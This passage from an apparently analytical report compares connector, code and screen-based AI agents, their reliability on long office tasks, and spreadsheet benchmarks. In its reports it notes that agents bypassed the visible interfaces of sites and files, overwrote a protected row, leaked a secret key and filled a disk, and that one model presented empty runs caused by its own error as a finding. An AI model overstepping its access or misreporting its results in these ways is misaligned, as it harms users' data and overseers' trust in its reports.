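Each connector adds descriptions of its tools to the text that the model reads. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with five connectors: GitHub's 35 tools take about 26,000 tokens, Slack's 11 take about 21,000, and three smaller connectors bring the total to 58 tools and about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. Anthropic has seen tool descriptions reach 134,000 tokens in its own systems.

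A long list of tools also makes mistakes more likely. According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong inputs, especially when tools have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel.

One remedy is to give the model a search tool and load other tool definitions only when the model searches for them. In Anthropic's example, this cut the context used before work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In Anthropic's tests with large tool collections, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the later Opus 4.5.

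Searching for tools doesn't shorten their results, which can be far longer than the tool definitions. If an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive to a customer database, the model reads the full text as the result of one tool call and then writes it out again as the input to another. Anthropic estimates that this uses up to 50,000 extra tokens. The model may also introduce errors as it copies.

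### Code that calls the tools

A script can move the transcript without the model reading it. The harness presents each tool to the model as a function in a programming language. The model writes a script that calls these functions, and the harness runs it in an isolated environment. When the script needs a result from a tool, it pauses, and the result goes back to the script instead of into the model's context.

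Anthropic's main example is a question about which members of a team have exceeded their travel budget for the quarter. With ordinary calls, the model requests the expenses of 20 people one at a time, receives more than 2,000 items and adds them up itself. With code, it could write something like this:

```python
over = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    items = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
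    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        over.append(person["name"])
print(over)
```

Only the two or three names that the program prints enter the model's context.

In an illustrative example from Anthropic with a great many tools, token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000. In its measurements on complex research tasks, average use fell by only 37%, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. Accuracy on one internal test of finding information rose from 25.6% to 28.5%.

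The method also hides evidence from the model. The program above adds up every expense, as does Anthropic's own version. If get_expenses also returned a laptop purchase, the program would count it against the travel limit. The model might notice the laptop if it read the items, but it sees only the names. Anthropic advises against the method where the model should reason about all the intermediate results. It also warns that running a model's code requires an isolated environment, resource limits and monitoring, requirements that direct calls avoid.

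Some developers drop connectors altogether. In a blog entry also titled *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) wrote that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and ordinary code libraries did the same jobs better.

### Websites that offer tools to agents

A website can also offer tools to agents so they don't have to use pages made for people. An online shop could run an MCP server with functions for searching its stock, filling a basket and paying. In a related proposal called NLWeb, each site accepts questions in plain language, such as a request for laptops under $1,000, and returns answers as data with standard labels. An agent can then compare several shops without having to handle a different format for each.

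For *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 shopping tasks. One agent browsed the ordinary pages through their accessibility trees, without screenshots. A second used MCP, and a third used NLWeb. The fourth searched an index of the shops' pages that the team had prepared, and made purchases with ready-made functions.

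The team scored answers with F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of returned offers that are correct and R is the share of correct offers that the agent returned. An agent that returns two of the three correct offers and one wrong one scores 0.67. The figures are averages over four models from 2025.

| Route | F1 | Fully correct | Tokens per task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 0.67 | 57% | 241,136 | 291 s | $0.52 |
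| MCP | 0.75 | 62% | 139,569 | 62 s | $0.27 |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 64% | 71,214 | 53 s | $0.10 |
| Prepared index | 0.77 | 68% | 46,667 | 50 s | $0.10 |

The savings in time and cost are large. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret. The browsing agent had to use each shop's ordinary search box, while the other three agents could search by meaning, so part of their lead may come from better search. Browsing also did better than MCP on some tasks. With GPT-4.1, the browsing agent completed every basket and checkout task, while the MCP agent completed 73%. On vague requests, such as finding a keyboard suited to working remotely, browsing scored slightly higher than MCP, 0.63 to 0.59.

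Ordinary pages need no extra work from the shop. MCP and NLWeb help only where the owner of a site chooses to provide them.

### The same office tasks without the browser

Artificial Analysis made a cleaner comparison in December 2026, when it repeated its 52 office tasks without a browser. The agents received the same briefs and files, but their only tools were for running code, viewing an image and ending the task. Some briefs still named commands in the Office interface, such as Cut.

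The top models gained two to three points, bringing them to or close to 100%. An attempt with GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.087 instead of $0.17, and one with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 instead of $2.90. Costs fell further on the firm's longer banking tasks, by about 80% for Terra and 90% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

For Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, code is better on both counts, though the difference in accuracy is small. Code suits this work unusually well because the formats are well documented, free libraries can edit them, and the grader checked only the saved files. Few other applications meet all three conditions.

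### What applications leave out

Supporters of working through the screen mainly reply that many less common programs, such as old finance software and industrial control systems, have no programming interface. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* repeats a 2018 estimate that 60% to 80% of business workflows can be done only through a graphical interface. The share may be lower now, because the estimate was made before MCP existed.

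An application's programming interface may cover only some of its functions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, tested this with 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, including an audio editor, a 3D design program and a spreadsheet. Screen agents could only look, click and type. Command-line agents had to use ready-made commands for each application, much like a connector's tools, and could not edit the files directly. Both groups had the same goals and starting files, and the same program checked the results.

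The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%, and GPT-5.4 passed only 24.3% using commands. In one task, the agent had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook. Screen agents used the visible label feature, but the commands offered no reliable way to create labels. Command-line agents did better on tasks that required building a definite structure, such as a four-page diagram with named boxes, where screen agents ran out of steps.

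Zhou and colleagues then found that the commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks in the tests. When the team had a model repair the commands until they covered every check, GPT-5.5's pass rate rose to 69.3%, ten percentage points above the best screen agent. Because the repair used the tests as a guide, 69.3% is an upper limit for these tasks and doesn't predict results on new ones. But the improvement shows that missing commands, rather than the model, caused much of the shortfall.

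Spreadsheets were an exception. GPT-5.5 passed 47.2% of those tasks with the original commands and 41.7% with the repaired ones, compared with 61.1% for the best screen agent. This seems to conflict with the results from Artificial Analysis, where agents without a screen came close to full marks in Excel. Newer models and different tasks explain some of the difference. The rules probably explain more, since Artificial Analysis let its agents write any program, while Zhou and colleagues limited theirs to a fixed set of commands. A model with only a connector can't write its own code to make up for a missing function.

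When the screen and text commands offer the same operations, a model performs about equally well with either. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built software for four tasks, such as finding a way through a 3D building and marking objects in a video. They gave the same model either a screen or text commands for identical operations. The scores were within four points on every task, and the screen was ahead on two. These are not office tasks, but the results support the view that the range of available operations matters more than whether the model clicks or types.

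Coverage also takes continuing work. When an application changes, someone has to update its connector, and until they do, the descriptions the model reads may be wrong. Some of the failures Zhou and colleagues examined happened because a command did not behave as documented.

### Edits that bypass the application

Editing a file directly can also bypass the checks an application runs on what users type. In Excel, for example, the owner of a sheet can require a price to be between 1 and 500. Excel then rejects 1,200 if someone types it into the cell, but a script that uses openpyxl can write it without any warning.

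*LongHorizon-Harness*, a paper on a system from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes two failures with the model Qwen 3.7-Plus. In one, an agent had to standardise a document's headings by applying styles in the word processor LibreOffice. It instead edited the file's underlying code and stopped when the headings looked right, but scored zero because the task required the LibreOffice workflow. In the other, the agent edited a spreadsheet file's code to repair a formula, but errors remained when the file was reopened.

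The zero reflects that task's rules more than the document's quality, and many users would not care how the agent applied the styles. The formula errors are more serious because the agent had changed the file without making it work. An agent that edits by script can reduce this risk by opening the file in the real application and recalculating it there before reporting back.

People may also find code harder to follow while it runs. *ClawGUI* argues that users cannot watch command-line operations or step in. The log helps afterwards, but only for users who can read it.

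### Agents that use both

Since each route has gaps, several teams have built agents that combine them. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, a managing model divides the work into subtasks and sends each one to either a screen agent or a command-line agent, depending on what has to change. Another agent then inspects the result. The system raised scores considerably, including from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses only the command line. The gains are therefore poor evidence that combining routes helps, and the system's developers attribute them to the way it tracks and checks progress.

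*Hybrid Computer Use* lets one model choose at every step whether to run code, take screenshots and click, or act through the accessibility tree, the structured list of items on the screen. In one call through the tree, the model can tick a box by its reference instead of its position, wait until the box shows as ticked, and receive a short list of what changed.

When a model switches between routes, an action through one can make its last view through another out of date. Before each click, the system compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the last screenshot. If a pop-up has appeared, the system blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. It makes a similar check before acting on an item in the tree.

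Wang and colleagues tested the system on the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0. With Claude Opus 5, it passed 35.2% of tasks under strict scoring, compared with 31.4% in the benchmark's official screen-based run, and the cost per task fell from $28.43 to $22.67. The advantage is less clear with GPT-6 Astra. The mixed system earned 72.4% of the available credit, while OpenAI reported 72.6% for its own computer-use setup, but OpenAI's figure covers only some of the tasks.

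The team also tested GPT-5.4 on the original OSWorld with parts of the system removed. Without the accessibility tree, its score fell from 65.6% to 62.8%. Without screenshots and clicks, its score barely changed, at 66.1%, but it needed 12% more steps. So the tree improved accuracy more than the screenshots did on these tasks. GPT-5.4 made 80% of its desktop calls through the tree, while Claude Opus 5.5 made 94% of its calls through the screen.

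Command-line access can help a model that otherwise works only through a screen. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports that this access let its developers' own model complete a net 41 more of 244 OSWorld tasks.

### What would settle the choice

A decisive trial would give one model the same tasks by each route, with every necessary operation available in both, and would check the whole result, including the parts the agent should have left unchanged. Artificial Analysis came close for Office files. No one has run such a trial for most other software, and the results so far depend heavily on which tasks the researchers chose. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), every command-line agent beat every screen agent, but the researchers had selected the 45 phone tasks to favour the command line. In *OpenComputer* (2026), screen agents passed more of the 343 desktop tasks than the command-line agent, which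 took about half as long as the faster screen agent.

Without running a trial, an office can list the operations a particular job requires and check whether the connector offers each one. If one is missing, the agent will need code or the screen for that step, however good the model is.

Cost depends on how often the job recurs. A connector pays for itself when

n × (s − c) > B,

where n is the number of tasks, s and c are the costs of one task by screen and by connector, and B is the cost of building and maintaining the connector. Suppose B is $5,000 and the connector saves as much per task as code did for Artificial Analysis. With Opus, which saved $1.96 a task, the office would recover the cost after about 2,550 tasks. With Terra, which saved 8.3 cents, it would take about 60,000. A script for an Excel workbook costs almost nothing to set up because the library already exists, so it pays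 from the start. For a specialised program that an office uses twice a month, the screen will usually be cheaper, and the falling price of models like Terra strengthens that case.

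## Whether agents can be left to finish long tasks

An agent saves money only if someone can use the result. The 98% scores on browser-based office work came from short tasks with clear briefs. Before handing over a morning's work, such as preparing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records, an employer needs to know whether an agent can work for hours without correction.

Some developers and commentators think the best models can be left to finish long tasks. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, tells users they can delegate "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". The company says the model fills in routine gaps by itself and waits for the user on consequential decisions. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, urged readers to be "far, far more unreasonable" in what they expect of agents, though its experience was mainly with coding. *Fable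 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a November post by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), recommended Anthropic's newest model for difficult, complex or long tasks.

Anthropic says the length of task AI systems can reliably complete alone has been doubling every four months, according to heeki in *moving faster than policy*. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in a year, for example from 15 minutes to two hours.

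Sceptics reply that success on short tasks is weak evidence that agents can handle hours of work across several applications. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) called agents "unreliable, slow and expensive" and said it was easier to do the work yourself. It argued that the older benchmarks made agents look more capable than they were by using static pages and clean text. Steelman Labs is a startup building a rival kind of screen agent, so it has a product to promote, as OpenAI does.

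### How errors compound

The simplest argument against long tasks is arithmetic. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is

P = pⁿ.

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The last column below uses 318 steps, a realistic length for a long office task.

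| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 73% |

Both sides can cite this table, because it shows why an agent that rarely errs may still fail most long tasks and why a small improvement in reliability at each step could make long tasks feasible quite suddenly.

The formula is too pessimistic about agents that correct themselves, because it treats every error as fatal. Opening the wrong menu usually costs one extra click. If an agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of success becomes

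P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ.

With p at 99% and r at 90%, the agent completes 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%.

Errors also tend to share a cause. In one recorded failure, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results", so a single misunderstanding produced 27 useless steps. Suppose an agent misreads the brief in one task out of ten, gets a tenth of its steps wrong in that task, and makes no errors in the other nine. Its average reliability per step is 99%, yet it completes 90% of its tasks.

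Shared causes can also make the formula too optimistic. An agent's checks can repeat its mistake, as with the misread figures in the office tasks, so r may be low for the errors that matter most. And p usually comes from short tests, but late in a long task the agent may be working from a condensed history that has lost a requirement, which makes its steps less reliable than the same steps in a fresh conversation.

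### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe repeated attempts at the same task. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

OpenAI tested Astra on SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 88% chance of success, Astra would solve a task on all four attempts only about 60% of the time. The 99.2% figure is relevant to users who can recognise a correct answer and retry until they get one, while the 60% figure is relevant to those who need every run to succeed.

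The same assumption predicts 99.98% within four attempts, slightly more than Astra achieved. Its failures therefore probably bunch on harder tasks, which would put the true pass^4 somewhat above 60%. To measure it, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and calculates the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%.

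In tests by the analyst firm Signal65, Claude Fable 5.1 failed 7 of every 100 workflows, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 14. An office that ran one such workflow every month, with an independent 7% chance of failure each time, would have a 42% chance of getting twelve correct results in a year. The average success rate would be the same if the agent always failed on the same 7% of workflows, but the office would be much better off because staff could learn which ones to keep for themselves.

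### A benchmark made of long workflows

*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on long computer tasks. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 in the first OSWorld.

In one workflow, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds the right amount among untidy receipts, traces orders through email and bank records, and gets the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email may change the claim while the agent works. If the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask the user, who is played by a language model that knows only a few relevant facts.

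The benchmark's developers built 31 imitation websites for such tasks, including email, banking and team chat, so that they could control what happened and inspect the result. Each task has an average of about 27 checkpoints. Programs check most of them, and a language model judges the rest, which account for 11.5% of the total score. The developers report both partial credit and the strict pass rate. These were the leading results at release:

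| Model | Strict pass rate | Partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |

The simple formula can fit the results very badly. If Opus 4.8 had an independent 54.8% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete about one task in eleven million. It completed one in five, so some tasks must have gone well throughout while others went wrong in many places.

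Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any task longer than that. This supports the sceptics, although each of these groups contains only a fraction of the 108 tasks.

But the models also failed most of the short tasks, which compounding errors alone do not explain. Of the tasks that a skilled person finishes within half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, meaning that the agents earned more than 70% of the credit on average. Another 44% were hard, meaning that they earned less than 30%. The developers conclude that trends in the length of software tasks AI can complete transfer only partly to general computer work, which is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's four-month doubling to office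 work.

### Where long tasks went wrong

*OSWorld 2.0* identifies five recurring problems from the records of its runs. The agents could generally click, type and write code, and they lost track of the task more often than they failed at these actions.

Many agents missed information or kept using it after it was out of date. In a purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget, but agents kept following the old rules. In a task involving a visa document, agents in weaker runs submitted an incomplete application instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence.

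Other agents could lose information from their working context, such as a detail from a receipt, long before they filled in the final form. OpenAI has since tried to address this in its Codex harness, which lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a session that no longer fit in its context window.

Agents also checked their work poorly. An agent might submit an expense claim without noticing wrong fields or missing documents, or notice a problem and not fix it. The models devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from and repairing errors. This suggests that they caught a low proportion of their errors, though it doesn't measure that proportion directly.

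Some agents lacked the specialist knowledge for the job. For example, they used a 3D design program to build a bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong dimensions. Some were too slow for a screen that moved. On a travel site, a pop-up drifted across the page, and its close button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed the purchasing task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 used the application's visible interface and kept the workbook intact, but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase.

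These findings count against part of Steelman Labs' explanation, which is that agents are held back mainly by clumsiness with the interface and work around it as a result. The company cites GPT-5.5, which booked a hotel suite by finding the site's internal programming interface and sending the reservation there. Agents did bypass the visible interface in about a third of the 216 runs that the benchmark's developers examined. But they failed mainly because they lost track of constraints and skipped checks, and better clicking would not fix either problem. Steelman's explanation fits the case of the moving pop-up much better.

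An agent can also finish a task but cause damage along the way. One uploaded a project that still contained a secret access key to GitLab, a site for sharing code. Another filled the disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio when about 398 megabytes were free. Newer models appear more careful. On OpenAI's internal safety benchmark for computer use, where lower is better, Astra scored 2.4%, compared with 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

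### What the newer scores count

Since June, companies and news sites have published OSWorld 2.0 scores of 62% to 73%, compared with the original 20.6%, but most of the apparent increase comes from a change of measure. OpenAI labels its scores, including 72.6% for Astra, as partial credit on the tasks that work without internet access. The most comparable earlier figure is therefore 54.8%, though it covers a different set of tasks.

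In August, Cross (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* that Simular's agent Sai had a "success rate" of 73%, and inferred that an agent could handle roughly three-quarters of such tasks without human intervention. Cross compares Sai with GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.57%, a figure the article attributes to OpenAI. Sol's figure is almost certainly partial credit, because it is close to the 65.7% partial score OpenAI later published for Sol and far above the known strict scores. Sai's 73% is probably partial credit too, in which case it doesn't support Cross's inference, because an agent can earn partial credit on tasks it doesn't finish. In June, a model earned 54.8% of the credit but finished only a fifth of the tasks.

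| Agent | Score | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, at release | 20.6% | Strict |
| Claude Opus 5, official screen-based run | 31.4% | Strict |
| Claude Opus 5, mixed screen and code system | 35.2% | Strict |
| Claude Opus 4.8, at release | 54.8% | Partial |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | Partial, offline tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | Partial, offline tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Partial, offline tasks |
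| Sai | 73% | Probably partial |

The two newer strict scores, from Wang and colleagues, mean that the best agents went from completing one task in five to about one in three within months. This progress makes it hard to defend Steelman Labs' claim in July that larger models and more tokens were a dead end. The best agents still leave about two tasks in three unfinished.

Reported scores on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, show a similar discrepancy. OpenAI's table gives Claude Fable 5 48.7%, while *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks that Fable answered itself. Different measures or settings could explain the gap.

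### Tests on professional work

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could do its staff's jobs. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It got one attempt per task and no human help.

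Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that met an average of 65% of Epoch's criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count this as failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities.

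In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

Epoch's test is small and reflects one employer's standards. It also leaves out a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once agents can do them will keep showing agents failing, even as they improve.

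The results from APEX-Agents look better for delegation. The company Mercor built this benchmark from multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, which agents do with Google's office tools. On the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* as of late September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5%, each with a margin of error of nearly five points, so the gap is too small to rank them reliably. The leaderboard overview does not define the percentage. If it is the share of tasks completed in full, it is strong evidence that agents can take on some professional work. An average share of criteria met would be close to Epoch's 65%, and much weaker evidence that agents can finish such tasks.

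The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. At the July rate, an agent would still fail about five projects in six, but a judgment based on the October figure would have been out of date within a year.

### When the scoring is wrong

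Low scores may be partly due to errors in the tests. In July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*). They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 16 runs the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work, and in 7 the task itself was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

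Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The judgments were difficult, and the share of verdicts considered wrong on those 104 runs ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the reviewer.

The audit modestly supports the view that agents are ready, because some agents did better than their scores. Agents had succeeded in 10.7% of the recorded failures, and only those would become passes. If the same share applied to Opus 5's failures on OSWorld 2.0, its strict score would rise from 31.4% to about 39%. The share may not apply, since Dong and colleagues audited older benchmarks with mostly short tasks, and the developers of OSWorld 2.0 had looked for this kind of error before release.

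Other audits differ on how common the problem is. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports roughly 18 more OSWorld runs that the official checker had wrongly failed. But *ProbeAgent* (2026) classified 940 failures on a different set of tasks and found that 95.0% were substantive and 3.1% were caused by the harness.

Dong and colleagues did not examine any passes, so they could not detect errors in the agents' favour. *Veritas* (2026) looked for errors in both directions in the checkers for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, and found that 27 would accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Across the benchmarks in that part of the audit, checkers were more often too lenient than too strict. The checker for a task in pricing financial options, for example, never tested a boundary that the task required. The 27 tasks show that correcting the scores could lower them as well as raise them, but not how often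 real agents benefited, because the auditors wrote some answers specifically to expose such flaws.

### What would settle the dispute

Current evidence supports the sceptics on long, open-ended work that nobody checks. The best agents still fail most of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0 under strict scoring, and the newest models did not meet Epoch's standard. The case for delegation is stronger when the task is well defined, as with Epoch's charts, and it is improving quickly.

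A better test would take one kind of job, such as expense claims, and vary its length from ten minutes to several hours. If the strict pass rate stayed high as the jobs got longer, the people who favour delegation would be right. If it fell while the agent's individual steps remained accurate, short tests would be a poor guide to long work. Experienced staff would need to do the same jobs under the same scoring, since people also make mistakes over several hours. Reviewers would have to check passes as well as failures, and look for damage outside the requested result.

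Agents should be tested on new tasks. Mercor extended BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, with its own questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60.5% on the extended version, compared with 88.5% on the original. The score may be lower because the new questions are harder, but developers may also have tuned their models to the public ones.

Measuring reliability also takes many runs of each task. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, a tester needs 59 independent runs without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Showing 99% reliability with the same confidence takes 299. The models Epoch tested had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, which was enough to show that they fell short but could not have shown that they were reliable. An office that produces a weekly report would need more than a year to complete 59 live runs. It could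 get an answer sooner by giving the agent the source files from past weeks and comparing its reports with the ones staff have already checked.

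## Whether a correct-looking spreadsheet can be relied on

An office that compares an agent's spreadsheet reports with ones its staff have already checked will probably start with the totals. These can match even when the workbook is wrong, because the agent may have typed a number where a formula belongs, or written a formula that adds the wrong cells but happens to give the right answer. Neither error has a visible effect until an input changes.

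### A workbook as a program

A cell can hold a value that someone typed or a formula that calculates a value from other cells. The formulas work as a small program, and the typed values are its inputs. Suppose the office adds a second tab to its supplies workbook, named Budget, where cell C3 contains =Supplies!B6*12 to project a year's spending. B6 is the total of the four prices above it. If the price of toner rises from 120 to 130, the spreadsheet application recalculates B6, which goes from 200 to 210, and then C3, which goes from 2,400 to 2,520.

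For each formula cell i, the application calculates

vᵢ = fᵢ(vⱼ, vₖ, …),

where fᵢ is the formula and vⱼ, vₖ and so on are the values of the cells it refers to. The application has to find an order in which every cell comes after the cells it depends on. In a real workbook this can involve thousands of links. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, cites a study of 9,120 spreadsheets from the energy company Enron that contained 20.3 million formula cells, or about 2,200 per file.

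People also record information in ways that no formula uses. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes workbooks in which colour marks a record as invalid, a comment changes the meaning of a figure, or a pasted picture contains a fact that appears in no cell. In the supplies sheet, someone might strike through the toner after returning it. Filters can make two totals on the same screen differ even when both formulas work as designed. If a filter hides the row for pens, =SUM(B2:B5) still includes their price, but =SUBTOTAL(9,B2:B5) leaves it out.

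### What a values-only copy leaves out

An agent with code tools often loads a tab into a *data frame*, a plain table in the computer's memory. Garre and colleagues point out that this keeps the values but drops the formats, comments and drawings. It also drops the formulas, so the agent sees 200 in B6 but cannot tell whether a formula calculated it or someone typed it.

The Python library openpyxl gives an agent access to more of a spreadsheet, including formulas, comments, colours and hidden rows, but, as in the supplies example, it doesn't calculate anything. An Excel file is a compressed folder of text files, and openpyxl only reads and edits that text. To produce a new result, it would need a *calculation engine*, software that carries out Excel's several hundred functions and works out the order in which to calculate the cells. Excel and LibreOffice each have one. *An agent with a spreadsheet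 engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) argues that agents should have one too, though the article comes from GRID, a company that makes such an engine.

openpyxl can also load each formula's last stored result in place of the formula, which is convenient for reading. But if a script opens a workbook this way and then saves it, the saved file keeps the last results and loses every formula. The sheet looks the same as before, and every calculation in it has become a hard-coded value.

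### Questions about real workbooks

Garre and colleagues at the data company Surge AI built GDP.xlsx to test whether agents can answer a professional's questions about files like these. Professionals in 13 fields, from construction to healthcare, wrote 70 requests, each about one workbook or plain data table. Together, the 70 files contain 2.18 million filled cells. The median file has about 3,600, and the largest has more than 300,000.

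The requests are short and rarely tell the agent where to look. In 41 tasks the agent must combine information from several tabs, and in 21 the answer depends on layout or formatting. In 14, the request contains a wrong figure or asks for something the file cannot provide, and the agent should point this out.

The agent has up to an hour, can use Python, openpyxl and LibreOffice, and replies in text. A second agent grades the reply against yes-or-no criteria and can open the file to check a claim. The benchmark has 791 of these criteria. In 39 tasks, they require the reply to include every member of a set and no extras.

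Garre and colleagues tested 20 model configurations, giving each five attempts at every task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest strict pass rate, at 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 29.1%. The median was 19.3%. The test had only 70 tasks, and a different selection of similar requests could easily move the top score by five or six points. The order of the leading models is therefore less certain than the fact that all of them failed most attempts. But scores are rising quickly. Argon scored 28 points higher than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

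### Six tenancies out of nine

One of the tasks is to make a table of "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks" from a workbook containing a landlord's records. A break is a clause that lets a tenant end the lease early. It stops being actionable once the deadline for giving notice has passed.

The agent must find the tenancies whose rent discounts are ending, then search a separate tab, BreakClauses, for the breaks that tenants can still use. Tenancies found only in the second search also belong in the table, and a filter in the workbook hides one of them.

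The model Muse Spark 1.3 found all six tenancies with discounts ending. It missed the three that qualified only because of a break. Every tenancy it listed belonged there, so its precision P was 6/6, or 1, and its recall R was 6/9, or 0.67. By the F1 measure used in the shopping experiment, the answer scores

2 × 1 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.80.

The table fails under strict scoring, which is fairer here because the table was for a rent forecast and it omits tenants who could leave. All six rows match the workbook, so the landlord could check each one and not notice that tenants are missing.

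GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake with a clinical data dictionary, a list of the codes used in a set of patient forms. It gave only three of the eight codes for housebound patients, though those three had the right values. In another task, Astra recommended two products as ready and wrote that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification. A tab recorded who was, and also showed that only one of the products was cleared. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the wrong electrical cabinet in an equipment register because the label of the right one appeared only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet.

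The agents had access to all of this evidence. Garre and colleagues note that a few lines of Python can list every tab, comment, filter and embedded image in a workbook. A harness could run this code before the agent starts, which might prevent some of these failures with little extra work. The agent would still have to work out that "actionable breaks" requires the BreakClauses tab and decide which records on it count.

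The 38.3% comes from tasks that professionals built around work in which AI models had already failed them, so it doesn't estimate how often agents can answer ordinary questions about spreadsheets. By contrast, the best agents scored 98% by screen on the 52 office tasks with clear briefs, and Artificial Analysis found that most of the lost points came from misread values. Many office requests probably fall between these two extremes. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) gives one result in that range, from 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents. The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, answered 54% of them correctly on all five attempts.

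### Building a financial model

GDP.xlsx grades only a written answer. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) had agents build complete financial workbooks from a written brief. Its tasks come from two financial modelling competitions and a training course. In one task, the agent reads about the purchase of a fictional company, Macrohard. It has to build linked forecasts of the company's profits, cash, and what it owns and owes, then calculate the investment's annual return over ten years.

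The researchers sorted the agents into three groups according to how they access the spreadsheet:

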